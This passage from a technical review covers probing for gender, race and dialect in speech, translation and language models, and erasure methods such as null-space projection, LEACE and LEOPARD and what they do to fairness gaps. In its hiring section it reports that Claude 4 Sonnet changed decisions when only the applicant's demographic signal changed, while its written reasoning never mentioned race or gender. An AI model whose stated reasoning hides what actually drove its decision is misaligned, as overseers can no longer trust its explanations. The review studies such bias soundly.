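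The disparity was not necessarily smaller in those languages, because E can be negative. Suppose E is +20 in a language with low decodability, 0 in one with medium decodability and −20 in one with high decodability. The correlation would be negative, but the disparity would be as large in the third language as in the first, with men at a disadvantage instead of women. The paper does not report the correlation between decodability and the absolute value of E, which would show whether decodability goes with equal treatment.

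The correlation would also be a poor reason to remove gender information. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce gender disparities by making gender harder to extract. But if the relationship were causal, doing so would worsen Whisper's performance for women relative to men, which would narrow the gap only in languages where Whisper currently performs worse for men.

The result also needs replication because it covers one model and one dataset, and because the researchers tried many other explanations. Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and word choice did not consistently account for the gaps, although pitch correlated at −0.83 for SeamlessM4T on one dataset. Decodability also barely correlated with the error rates of women and men separately (−0.003 and 0.13), perhaps because error rates differ so much between languages for other reasons.

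### When the correct answer depends on gender

Unlike a correct transcript in speech recognition, a correct translation can depend on who is speaking. To translate "I was born in Paris" into French, a system has to choose between "né" for a man and "née" for a woman. The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, so a system that translates speech can only use the speaker's voice or follow a default.

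Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, studied three systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. One is an encoder-decoder trained specifically for speech translation. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which compresses the speech representation and converts it into a form the text model can use. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a speaker uses "she" or "he", and counted how often each system chose the correct gendered form for words about the speaker.

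The table gives averages over the three languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the results for women and men.

| System | Probe: balanced accuracy | Correct forms, women | Correct forms, men | Translation: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 58.1% | 14.3% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 63.1% | 50.7% | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Encoder-decoder | 94.7% | 78.5% | 92.3% | 85.4% |

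Fucci and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 between the probe's F1 score and the accuracy of the gendered forms. They conclude that encoding gender makes systems fairer for women, contrary to the usual view that removing it does. Most of the gender information seems to disappear in the adapters. The probe's F1 score for ZeroSwot was 89.6 before the adapter, not far below the encoder-decoder's 94.6, but fell to 61.4 after it.

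The R² is based on nine points, one for each combination of three systems and three languages. Within each system, decodability varied little between languages, and its pooled correlation with translation accuracy was about −0.09. Almost all of the relationship therefore comes from differences between the three systems. With each system counted once, the correlation is 0.993, which is just short of significance for three points. The systems also differ in architecture, training data and general quality, with ZeroSwot translating best overall and the encoder-decoder worst.

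A close relationship is less surprising in this task than in occupation prediction, because a system that chooses between "né" and "née" is classifying the speaker's gender. It uses the same representation as the probe, so it cannot be more accurate than the best possible probe. Translation accuracy is below probe accuracy for all three systems in the table. The correlation shows that the systems use much of the gender information they have, which a probe alone could not establish. But this does not imply that decodability would reduce bias in a task where gender is irrelevant.

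In such a task, the correct form is feminine for every woman and masculine for every man, so the base rates differ by 100 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon's bound then implies that if gender were completely undecodable, the error rates for women and men would add up to at least 100%. SeamlessM4T comes close, with error rates of 86% for women and 10% for men, a total of 96%.

The bound does not determine how errors are divided between the groups. A system that chose at random would be wrong half the time for everyone, while one that always used the masculine would be right for every man and wrong for every woman. Both satisfy demographic parity, since neither uses the speaker's gender. In practice, systems trained on text with more masculine forms tend towards the masculine, so low decodability hurts women most. This masculine default also explains why the gap between women and men does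 not follow decodability closely. The gap is 76 points for SeamlessM4T, 24 for ZeroSwot and 14 for the encoder-decoder. It shrinks mostly between the first two systems, although decodability increases mostly between the last two.

A model can still default to masculine forms when gender is easy to decode from its representations. When the probe correctly identified a woman from the encoder-decoder's representation, the system sometimes used a masculine form anyway, in 33 cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian. The opposite error occurred two to four times per language. In one Italian translation, a woman who describes herself as a researcher and a professor is called "ricercatrice" (feminine) and "professore" (masculine). The representation evidently encoded her gender, but the system used it for only one of the two words. Fucci and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about professions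 sometimes override the gender cues in the speaker's voice.

They do not recommend that systems infer gender from voices in general. A voice may not match a person's gender identity, and the risk of error is higher for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. A system could translate correctly without any gender information from the voice by avoiding gendered forms, where the sentence allows it, or by asking users which forms they prefer.

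### Gender in text translation

Text translation raises the same problem when the sentence contains a clue to a person's gender. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the pronoun shows that the developer is a woman, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) compared systems that share one encoder and decoder among all languages with systems that have separate ones for each language, all trained on the same data. Classifiers predicted the person's gender more accurately from the separate encoders' representations of both the occupation word and the word "the" before it. Since "the" has no gender in English, any gender information in its representation must come from the rest of the sentence.

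The table shows how the systems translated such sentences from English after training on five languages. The last two columns give the differences in performance between men and women and between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Target language | Encoders and decoders | Correct gender | Men minus women | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Shared | 51.7% | 28.5 | 6.8 |
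| German | Separate | 65.5% | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Spanish | Shared | 44.8% | 43.4 | 6.8 |
| Spanish | Separate | 57.9% | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| French | Shared | 43.7% | 36.9 | 2.3 |
| French | Separate | 49.1% | 21.5 | 11.4 |
| Russian | Shared | 35.4% | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| Russian | Separate | 32.1% | 36.0 | 11.6 |

In German, Spanish and French, the systems with more decodable gender were more accurate and less biased towards men. But their difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was larger in all four languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues explain that the shared systems do poorly on both kinds of sentence, which leaves little room for a difference. A system that made every occupation masculine would have no stereotype difference. So even within one experiment, decodability can go with more bias or less, depending on the metric.

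The relationship was also weak. Adding Russian to the training data changed the classifiers' results only slightly, ranging from a 1% gain to a 3% loss. But accuracy rose from 56.3% to 65.5% for the German system with separate encoders, and fell from 51.7% to 44.8% for the Spanish system with shared encoders.

Current language models have not solved the problem. *ConGA* (2026) found that two translation systems based on large language models defaulted to masculine forms when the English text was ambiguous. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested whether such models use a gender clue when the text contains one. They had models translate pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" into Italian, and counted a pair as correct only if the model used the right form in both. A model that ignores the pronoun fails every pair, even though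 it gets one of the two sentences right.

Llama 2, a general-purpose model from 2023, chose the correct gender in 48.9% of sentences but only 13.1% of pairs. TowerInstruct, which is Llama 2 with further training for translation, was correct in 58.6% of sentences and 36.7% of pairs. Compared with Llama 2, its accuracy rose from 23.3% to 52.0% for women but fell from 80.8% to 72.9% for men. An intermediate version, trained on more text but not yet on translation instructions, did no better than Llama 2. Manna and colleagues tested whether the pronoun affects the translation, but they did not train gender probes, which could show whether a model encodes the pronoun at all.

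### What correlations across models leave open

The attribute can affect fairness even when the correlation between leakage and fairness is near zero. In Han and colleagues' experiment, giving a model the attribute widened the gap by 34 points with skewed data and narrowed it by 8 points with balanced data. A comparison mixing both kinds of model could produce almost any correlation, depending on how many of each it included. Similarly, adversarial training might improve fairness by lowering leakage and FairBatch by other means, and the correlation across methods would not reveal the difference.

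A strong correlation does not establish that decodability affects performance, because something else may influence both. For instance, Whisper's training data may include more recordings of women in some languages than in others, which could make women's voices in those languages easier to distinguish from men's and easier to transcribe. Attanasio and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI has not released information about the gender of the speakers in the training data.

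A correlation also doesn't show which gender information a model uses. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found gender in the representations of every word in a French-to-English system, and concluded that it reaches the translation by several routes. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) describes probing results as correlational and recommends changing the representation to see whether the translation changes. It cites an earlier experiment in which altering individual neurons associated with grammatical properties changed the tense of the translations fairly reliably but had less effect on gender.

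In speech translation, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, went beyond correlation by altering the input. They studied the same encoder-decoder as Fucci and colleagues, along with systems of a different design. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder received nothing from the recording. Between the masculine and feminine forms of each word, the decoder gave the masculine an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language. The masculine share in the training data was 68% to 71%, so the decoder exaggerated the imbalance.

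They then restored the recording and hid the sound features that most affected the choice of form. Hiding 1% to 20% of these features reversed the encoder-decoder's choice in 37% to 47% of cases. It reversed 52% to 67% of the feminine forms but only 19% to 25% of the masculine ones, which is consistent with a system that defaults to the masculine unless the voice indicates otherwise. In the reversed cases, the most influential word was often "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice.

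This shows that the voice affects the translation in those cases. But hiding part of a recording changes everything the encoder computes from it, so the system may not use the same features of the representation as the probe.

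## Removing the attribute and measuring what changes

Editing the representation is a direct test of whether a model's bias depends on the information that a probe can read. If researchers delete gender information and the TPR gap shrinks, the gap depended on something they deleted. If the gap stays the same, as it did in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' retrieval systems, either the gap has another source or the model uses gender information in a form that the deletion missed.

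Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a general method in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties, such as each word's part of speech, from BERT's representations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Since any deletion can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions. Only a larger drop than this control produces suggests that the model used the property. In a second control, they supplied the correct value of the deleted property and checked whether performance recovered, which would suggest that the deletion had destroyed little else.

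Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly hurt it, although a probe could predict those boundaries well. How well a probe could predict a property was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it.

### Null-space projection in two dimensions

Elazar and colleagues deleted properties with iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. It repeats three steps:

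1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace each representation h with h − (w · h)w, which sets the probe's score to zero for everyone.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing the larger group.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, which average (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men. Within each gender, both coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.75. The best linear probe has the weights (0.8, −0.6) and classifies 93% of people correctly. It uses the second coordinate, even though that coordinate alone contains no information about gender, because subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of the noise in the first.

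A person at (2, 1) has a score of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so the projection moves this person to (2, 1) − (0.8, −0.6) = (1.2, 1.6). Everyone now lies on the line through (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The women's average is (0.36, 0.48) and the men's is (−0.36, −0.48), so a second probe still classifies 68% correctly. Deleting the second probe's direction moves everyone to (0, 0), which removes all the remaining information about gender and everything else, including any evidence about occupation in the second coordinate.

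In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this weakness is general. Even if the features that define an attribute are enough for perfect accuracy, a probe is likely to use other features that correlate with them. Deleting what the probe uses can then damage features the task needs while leaving some of the attribute behind. In the worst case, it destroys all the information relevant to the task. Their proofs also cover adversarial training, which relies on a probe too, and their experiments on artificial data, MNLI and tweets confirmed the problem. They advise caution in using these methods for fairness.

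### LEACE

LEACE avoids the repeated rounds. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *LEACE*, proved that linear probes fail exactly when every group has the same average representation. "Fail" means that a probe trained with a standard convex loss, such as logistic regression, does no better than one that ignores the representation. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. LEACE replaces h with

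$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a linear probe's score for the person. Null-space projection would subtract along the probe's weights, whereas LEACE subtracts along the line between the two group averages, which makes the averages equal. In the example, LEACE moves the person at (2, 1) to (0.75, 1) and, in general, anyone at (h₁, h₂) to (0.75h₂, h₂). The averages for women and men both become (0, 0), and the second coordinate doesn't change. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the representations least, as measured by average squared distance.

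The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes or to fairness, because groups with equal averages can still differ in spread.

### The first results on Bias in Bios

Both methods reduced the TPR gap on Bias in Bios. With BERT's representations, null-space projection cut the root mean square of the gaps across occupations from about 18 to 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy on occupations fell from about 81% to 75%. Belrose and colleagues also used BERT, and LEACE reduced linear probes for gender to chance. They tested the edited representations with the original classification layer and with one they retrained after erasure:

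| | Accuracy on occupations | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 19.8 |
| After LEACE, original layer | 77.3% | 8.4 |
| After LEACE, retrained layer | 78.1% | 15.8 |

With the original layer, decodability and bias both fell, and task accuracy dropped by two points. This suggests that the layer had been using the linear gender information. Retraining reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias, but linear probes remained at chance, so probing alone would not have detected the reversal.

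One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average vectors of women and men overall, not within each occupation. Most nurses are women, so a representation that encodes occupation places the average woman closer to "nurse" than the average man. To make the averages equal, LEACE shifts women's vectors away from "nurse" relative to men's. The same shift applies within each occupation, so female and male nurses can end up with different averages. A retrained layer can also use nonlinear traces of gender, and Shen and colleagues' attacker could still predict gender easily after null-space projection.

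### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Recent methods are also designed to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of dimensions and searches for the projection that makes the whole distribution of women's vectors match that of men's. A two-stage version applies LEACE first. They compared it with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which pass the vectors through a neural network trained to scatter members of the same group. The table gives their results with BERT on Bias in Bios. The probe is a small neural network, and always guessing the larger group is right 53.5% of the time. The demographic parity gap is the sum of the differences between women's and men's prediction rates over all 28 occupations.

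| Method | Probe accuracy for gender | Accuracy on occupations | TPR gap (points) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 79.5% | 15.6 | 0.57 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 | 0.28 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 6.6 | 0.29 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 | 0.29 |

All four methods reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance but only about halved the TPR gap. The method that left gender least decodable also left the largest gap. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell by 24 to 28 points, which may explain part of the reduction in the gap, since a classifier that predicts the same occupation for everyone has no TPR gap.

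A milder setting, LEACE followed by LEOPARD at 250 dimensions, gives a fairer test. Accuracy was 70.1%, and the gap was 10.6 points, about a third smaller than the original gap. The correlation between the gaps and the percentage of women in each occupation fell much further, from 0.84 to 0.13. This edit therefore removed most of the tendency to reproduce the existing gender imbalance, but left sizeable gaps that do not follow that imbalance.

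The last column of the table also suggests that the probe missed some information about gender. For the 50-dimension version, the total variation distance between the predictions for women and for men is 0.145, half the demographic parity gap. By the earlier formula, someone who saw only the predicted occupations could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. The probe received the whole representation, yet its accuracy was only 0.6 points above always guessing the larger group.

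Better erasure would not necessarily close the TPR gap on this dataset, because overall independence conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. Balanced data avoid this conflict. Saillenfest and Lemberger also used a set of tweets balanced by sentiment and dialect, where the original gap was 15.0 points and a probe identified the dialect with 88.0% accuracy. KRaM lowered probe accuracy to 53.7% and the gap to 6.6 points. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions had a higher probe accuracy (56.8%) but a smaller gap (4.2 points). Its sentiment accuracy was also lower, at 67.4% against 73.9% for KRaM, so the two gaps are again not directly comparable.

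Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, showed that erasure need not reduce accuracy so much. They trained an encoder to compress BERT's vector into a code, and a decoder to reconstruct the vector from the code and the person's gender. A penalty discouraged any statistical dependence between the code and gender. Because the decoder received gender separately, the code could omit gender but had to keep everything else. On Bias in Bios, probes predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, and a classifier predicted occupations with about 74%. When gender was equally decodable, the best previous method, Obliviator, reached 61% on occupations.

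Tweets were the only data on which the researchers measured the fairness of a classifier trained on the erased codes. The classifier had a TPR gap of about 4 points and a sentiment accuracy of roughly 70%. Several kinds of probe predicted dialect at most one point more accurately than always guessing the more common one. A statistical test still detected some dependence on dialect in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000 tweets. The researchers state that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

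A different edit, tested on Bias in Bios, decoded women's codes with the label "man", so that the reconstructed vectors should look like men's. A gender probe trained on the original vectors then classified 99.9% of these women as men, but the occupation classifier still had a TPR gap of 10.5 points between people originally labeled as women and those labeled as men. The probe was not retrained after the edit, so it could not detect gender information in a new form, and its failure reveals little about a classifier that uses the same vectors.

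### Erasure without attribute labels

All these methods require each person's gender or race during training, information that developers often lack for legal or privacy reasons. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what people write about themselves. The task is to predict whether readers found an answer helpful on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An existing method, SAL, deletes the directions in the answers' representations that vary most closely with an attribute label. The new version, H-SAL, replaces the label with a language model's representation of the answer writer's "About Me" text.

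The table shows some of the TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. H-SAL and the random control each delete 50 directions, while SAL deletes far fewer.

| Attribute and site | No erasure | Random directions | SAL (labels) | H-SAL (self-descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, StackOverflow | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
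| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

For reputation and country, self-descriptions worked about as well as labels, and deleting 50 random directions as a control did not have the same effect. Accuracy on StackOverflow fell by about two points. Neither method did much for gender. The researchers inferred gender from first names, and the SuperUser test data contain only 188 examples for each gender, so a change of one point could easily be due to chance.

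Shao and colleagues probed the self-descriptions and could predict gender from them with 62% to 75% accuracy. Their experiment shows that deleting certain directions reduces gaps. But they did not probe the answers' representations after erasure, so the experiment does not show how much of each attribute remained decodable.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied attribute removal to language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averages over the four.

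With short prompts, the instructions worked, and interview rates in the open models differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The differences grew to as much as 12 points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

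The gaps were hard to predict from the prompt. Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

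The researchers then edited the internal representations of four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in its 12B and 27B sizes. They did this separately for race and gender:

1. They ran each model on an artificial set of decision scenarios and averaged its representations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
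3. They computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every vector v to that midpoint, at every layer and every word:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the averages for White and Black applicants lie at 3 and 1 along u, for example, every vector ends up at 2.

Editing reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the researchers removed names and signalled race through alumni network membership, comparing Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from explicit signals in artificial scenarios but still worked on real résumés with indirect clues. This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on a general representation of race.

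The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. However, setting the position along u to zero instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An edit can thus break a model by giving it unusual values rather than by removing information it needs.

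The experiment does not show that the attributes became undecodable. Karvonen and Marks report no probe accuracy in their main results, and the edit does not guarantee that probes fail. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the line between the two groups' averages, so the averages can still differ in other directions, and a linear probe could detect that difference. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase everything the model represents about them. If probes can still decode race after the edit, these models would combine high decodability with almost no gap.

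### A comparison from chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to test whether demographic information in medical models leads to unequal diagnosis and whether it creates a privacy risk by letting an attacker tell if a patient's X-ray was in the training data. They erased sex, race and age together from the representations of two image models and trained new classifiers on the edited representations.

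Erasure did not reduce the privacy risk. For the most exposed model, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Erasure did change diagnosis for some groups. With one model, the classifier declared patients with a disease healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group, and erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With the other model, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

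The results for sex differed from those for age. In the second model, a neural-network probe could still identify sex almost perfectly after LEACE (AUROC 0.994), but the gap between women and men was near zero both before and after. So even within one model, decodability was a poor predictor of which groups the classifier treated unequally.

### When the removed information was useful

Any erasure method can also remove task information. If men are more common among emergency nurses than among other nurses, deleting everything that predicts gender also deletes some evidence of a nurse's specialty. Simai and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one of three useful coordinates was related to the attribute. As they strengthened the relationship, probes for the attribute stayed at chance after erasure, but less of that coordinate could be recovered. The other two remained almost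 fully recoverable. A fall in accuracy after erasure may therefore mean that the classifier used the attribute itself or legitimate evidence correlated with it. Deleting random directions cannot distinguish these explanations, because random directions have no special connection to either the attribute or the correlated evidence.

Some information about a group may even help a model serve its members. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer give the example of dialect, which reveals something about a writer's identity but can also be important for understanding the text. They do not test this argument, but Han and colleagues' gated model supports it. Giving that model the author's dialect made its sentiment predictions fairer when the training data were balanced.

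## Probes and behaviour in current large language models

Karvonen and Marks ran their hiring experiments on general chat models, which have no classification layer trained for a single task. The last layer of a chat model predicts the next word, and the prompt determines what decision that word expresses. The same model can treat groups equally in one prompt and unequally in another, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. A single probe accuracy therefore cannot predict the model's bias in every prompt.

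A chat model also has no single representation to probe, because it computes a vector for every word at every layer, and each word's vector draws on those of earlier words. Even if a probe cannot predict gender from the last word's vector in a middle layer, later layers may still get it from the vectors of earlier words. The upper bounds on the gap hold only for a probe that receives everything the rest of the model receives.

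The attribute may also belong to the user rather than to a person described in the text. A résumé usually contains a name, but users seldom state their gender or race, so a model can only infer these from clues such as topics and phrasing.

### Reading the user's identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotyped topics change what a probe predicts about the user. They built 14,000 template-based conversations in which a simulated user says hello and then asks for advice over six rounds. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained linear probes on introductions in which users state their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or give no such information. The probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions in all three models.

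They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never mentions race but likes things such as miso soup. With stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the content was neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Yet when users asked the models directly about their own identity, at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group. The stereotype did appear in some answers to indirect questions. For example, when the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Whether the same internal signal is accompanied by stereotyped answers can thus depend on the question.

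The researchers also tested whether the models use the directions that the probes found. In some conversations, the user states one identity but discusses topics associated with another. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the models' representations made the models mention that group more often. When users had not stated an identity, the researchers steered towards the probe's "no information" class instead. This generally failed to remove the stereotyped identity, and indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

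Artificial conversations can make users' attributes seem easier to predict than they are. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B that predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a simple classifier that receives only the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the user's messages. The classifier reached 91% to 98% accuracy. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording contained strong cues. High probe accuracy on such data does not establish that a model forms a representation of its user, though the model may do so.

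Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 conversations between chat models and real people who had reported their own demographics. They added questions about salaries, medical care, benefits, law and politics to each conversation, and compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the difference between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. In yes-or-no answers, the average difference ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points depending on the subject, and the largest was 4.9.

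Probes on Llama and Gemma were also much weaker than they were on artificial conversations. Their best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size. Even these scores leave room for much more bias than the researchers found. By the earlier formula, an accuracy of 70% would allow a 40-point gap in a yes-or-no answer.

The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

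| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Conversation topics can still disadvantage a group. Younger users talk about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. This helps explain why younger users received slightly lower figures. A probe for age cannot show whether a model has inferred the user's age, because the probe may only be detecting the topic.

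### Phrasing and names

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared two possible cues to a user's gender. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once with and once without features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely", and "we" in place of "I".

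The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Women-associated phrasing tended to produce plainer answers, with shorter words and a lower reading level, although not for every model and type of document. It also made answers less formal in all three types of document. Imitation of the prompt did not fully account for the differences in complexity, since prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in answer complexity.

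In a second experiment, they added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. They then trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict the phrasing and the gender of the name:

| Cue | Best probe accuracy | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | 98.8% | Plainer and less formal |
| Gender of the sign-off name | 71.7% | No significant effect |

Phrasing was easier to decode than names and had the larger effect on output, but this is weak evidence that decodability and effect are linked. The researchers probed Llama, whereas the paper's output results come from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, and it names no other model for the experiment with names. They also averaged the vectors of all the words in the prompt before probing. Phrasing changes many of those words while a name changes only one, and this difference alone would make phrasing easier to decode.

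The probe for phrasing predicts which of two versions GPT-4 wrote, not anyone's gender. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender, partly because both probes were most accurate at the fifth layer. But probes for two unrelated properties can be most accurate at the same layer, and the paper describes the two signals as largely separate within that layer. Van Koevering and Field also replaced the representations of one version with those of the other, which changed the model's predictions most in the early layers. This supports the claim that phrasing affects the output, but not the claim that it does so because of gender.

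Real women and men probably differ less than the two versions do. About 5% of real prompts from the same source contained hedges such as "maybe", and fewer than 1% contained tag questions such as "isn't it?"

### Equal decisions and unequal representations

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly a model represents someone as competent and whether this varies by group. They averaged the model's representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The result is a direction for expertise, and a person's expertise score is the position of the model's representation of them along it.

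One study tested Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B on 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. After each question, the user added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The smaller Gemma model gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender but did vary with income, so the income difference was also visible in behaviour.

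They also used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and asked whether to hire each candidate. To check that the expertise direction matters, they added it to the representations or subtracted it. The table shows the resulting hiring rates:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
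| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without these changes, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller nevertheless report that the internal signals influencing hiring differ between groups, and conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the bias in a model's representations.

The internal differences are less certain than this conclusion suggests. According to a caption in the paper, the overall differences by race and gender in the question task were not significant, although there were significant differences within particular occupations. For Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is a poor guide to that model's decisions. A hiring decision also changes only if a difference is large enough to turn a yes into a no. Llama accepted 95% of candidates, so small differences between groups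 were unlikely to affect its decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a similar contrast in mortgage decisions. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name suggests a Black or a White person. The model approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. But the distance between the groups' average representations at the last word grew from zero to about 1,200 across the layers, and fell only at the very end. Comparisons between names associated with the same race suggest that this distance was not merely a reaction to a change of name. Because the averages differ, a linear probe could predict race better than chance, by a margin that depends on how widely the representations vary within each group.

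Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of the difference between the Black and White averages to individual representations. In the middle layers, this could reverse nearly all decisions. Moving White applicants towards the Black average changed Gemma's decisions far more than moving Black applicants towards the White average, but in Qwen2.5 14B the second move had the larger effect. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40, so these edits changed the representations much more than a change of name would. Large edits in this direction can change decisions, but the equal approval rates indicate that the applicants' names did not affect them.

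Both studies treat internal differences as a warning about what a model might do under other conditions. Orgad and colleagues' retraining test somewhat supports this, because compression predicted a model's bias after retraining better than its bias before. A new prompt could have the same effect as a new classification layer. Neither study tested this, which would require comparing many models to see whether those with larger internal differences become more biased when the prompt changes.

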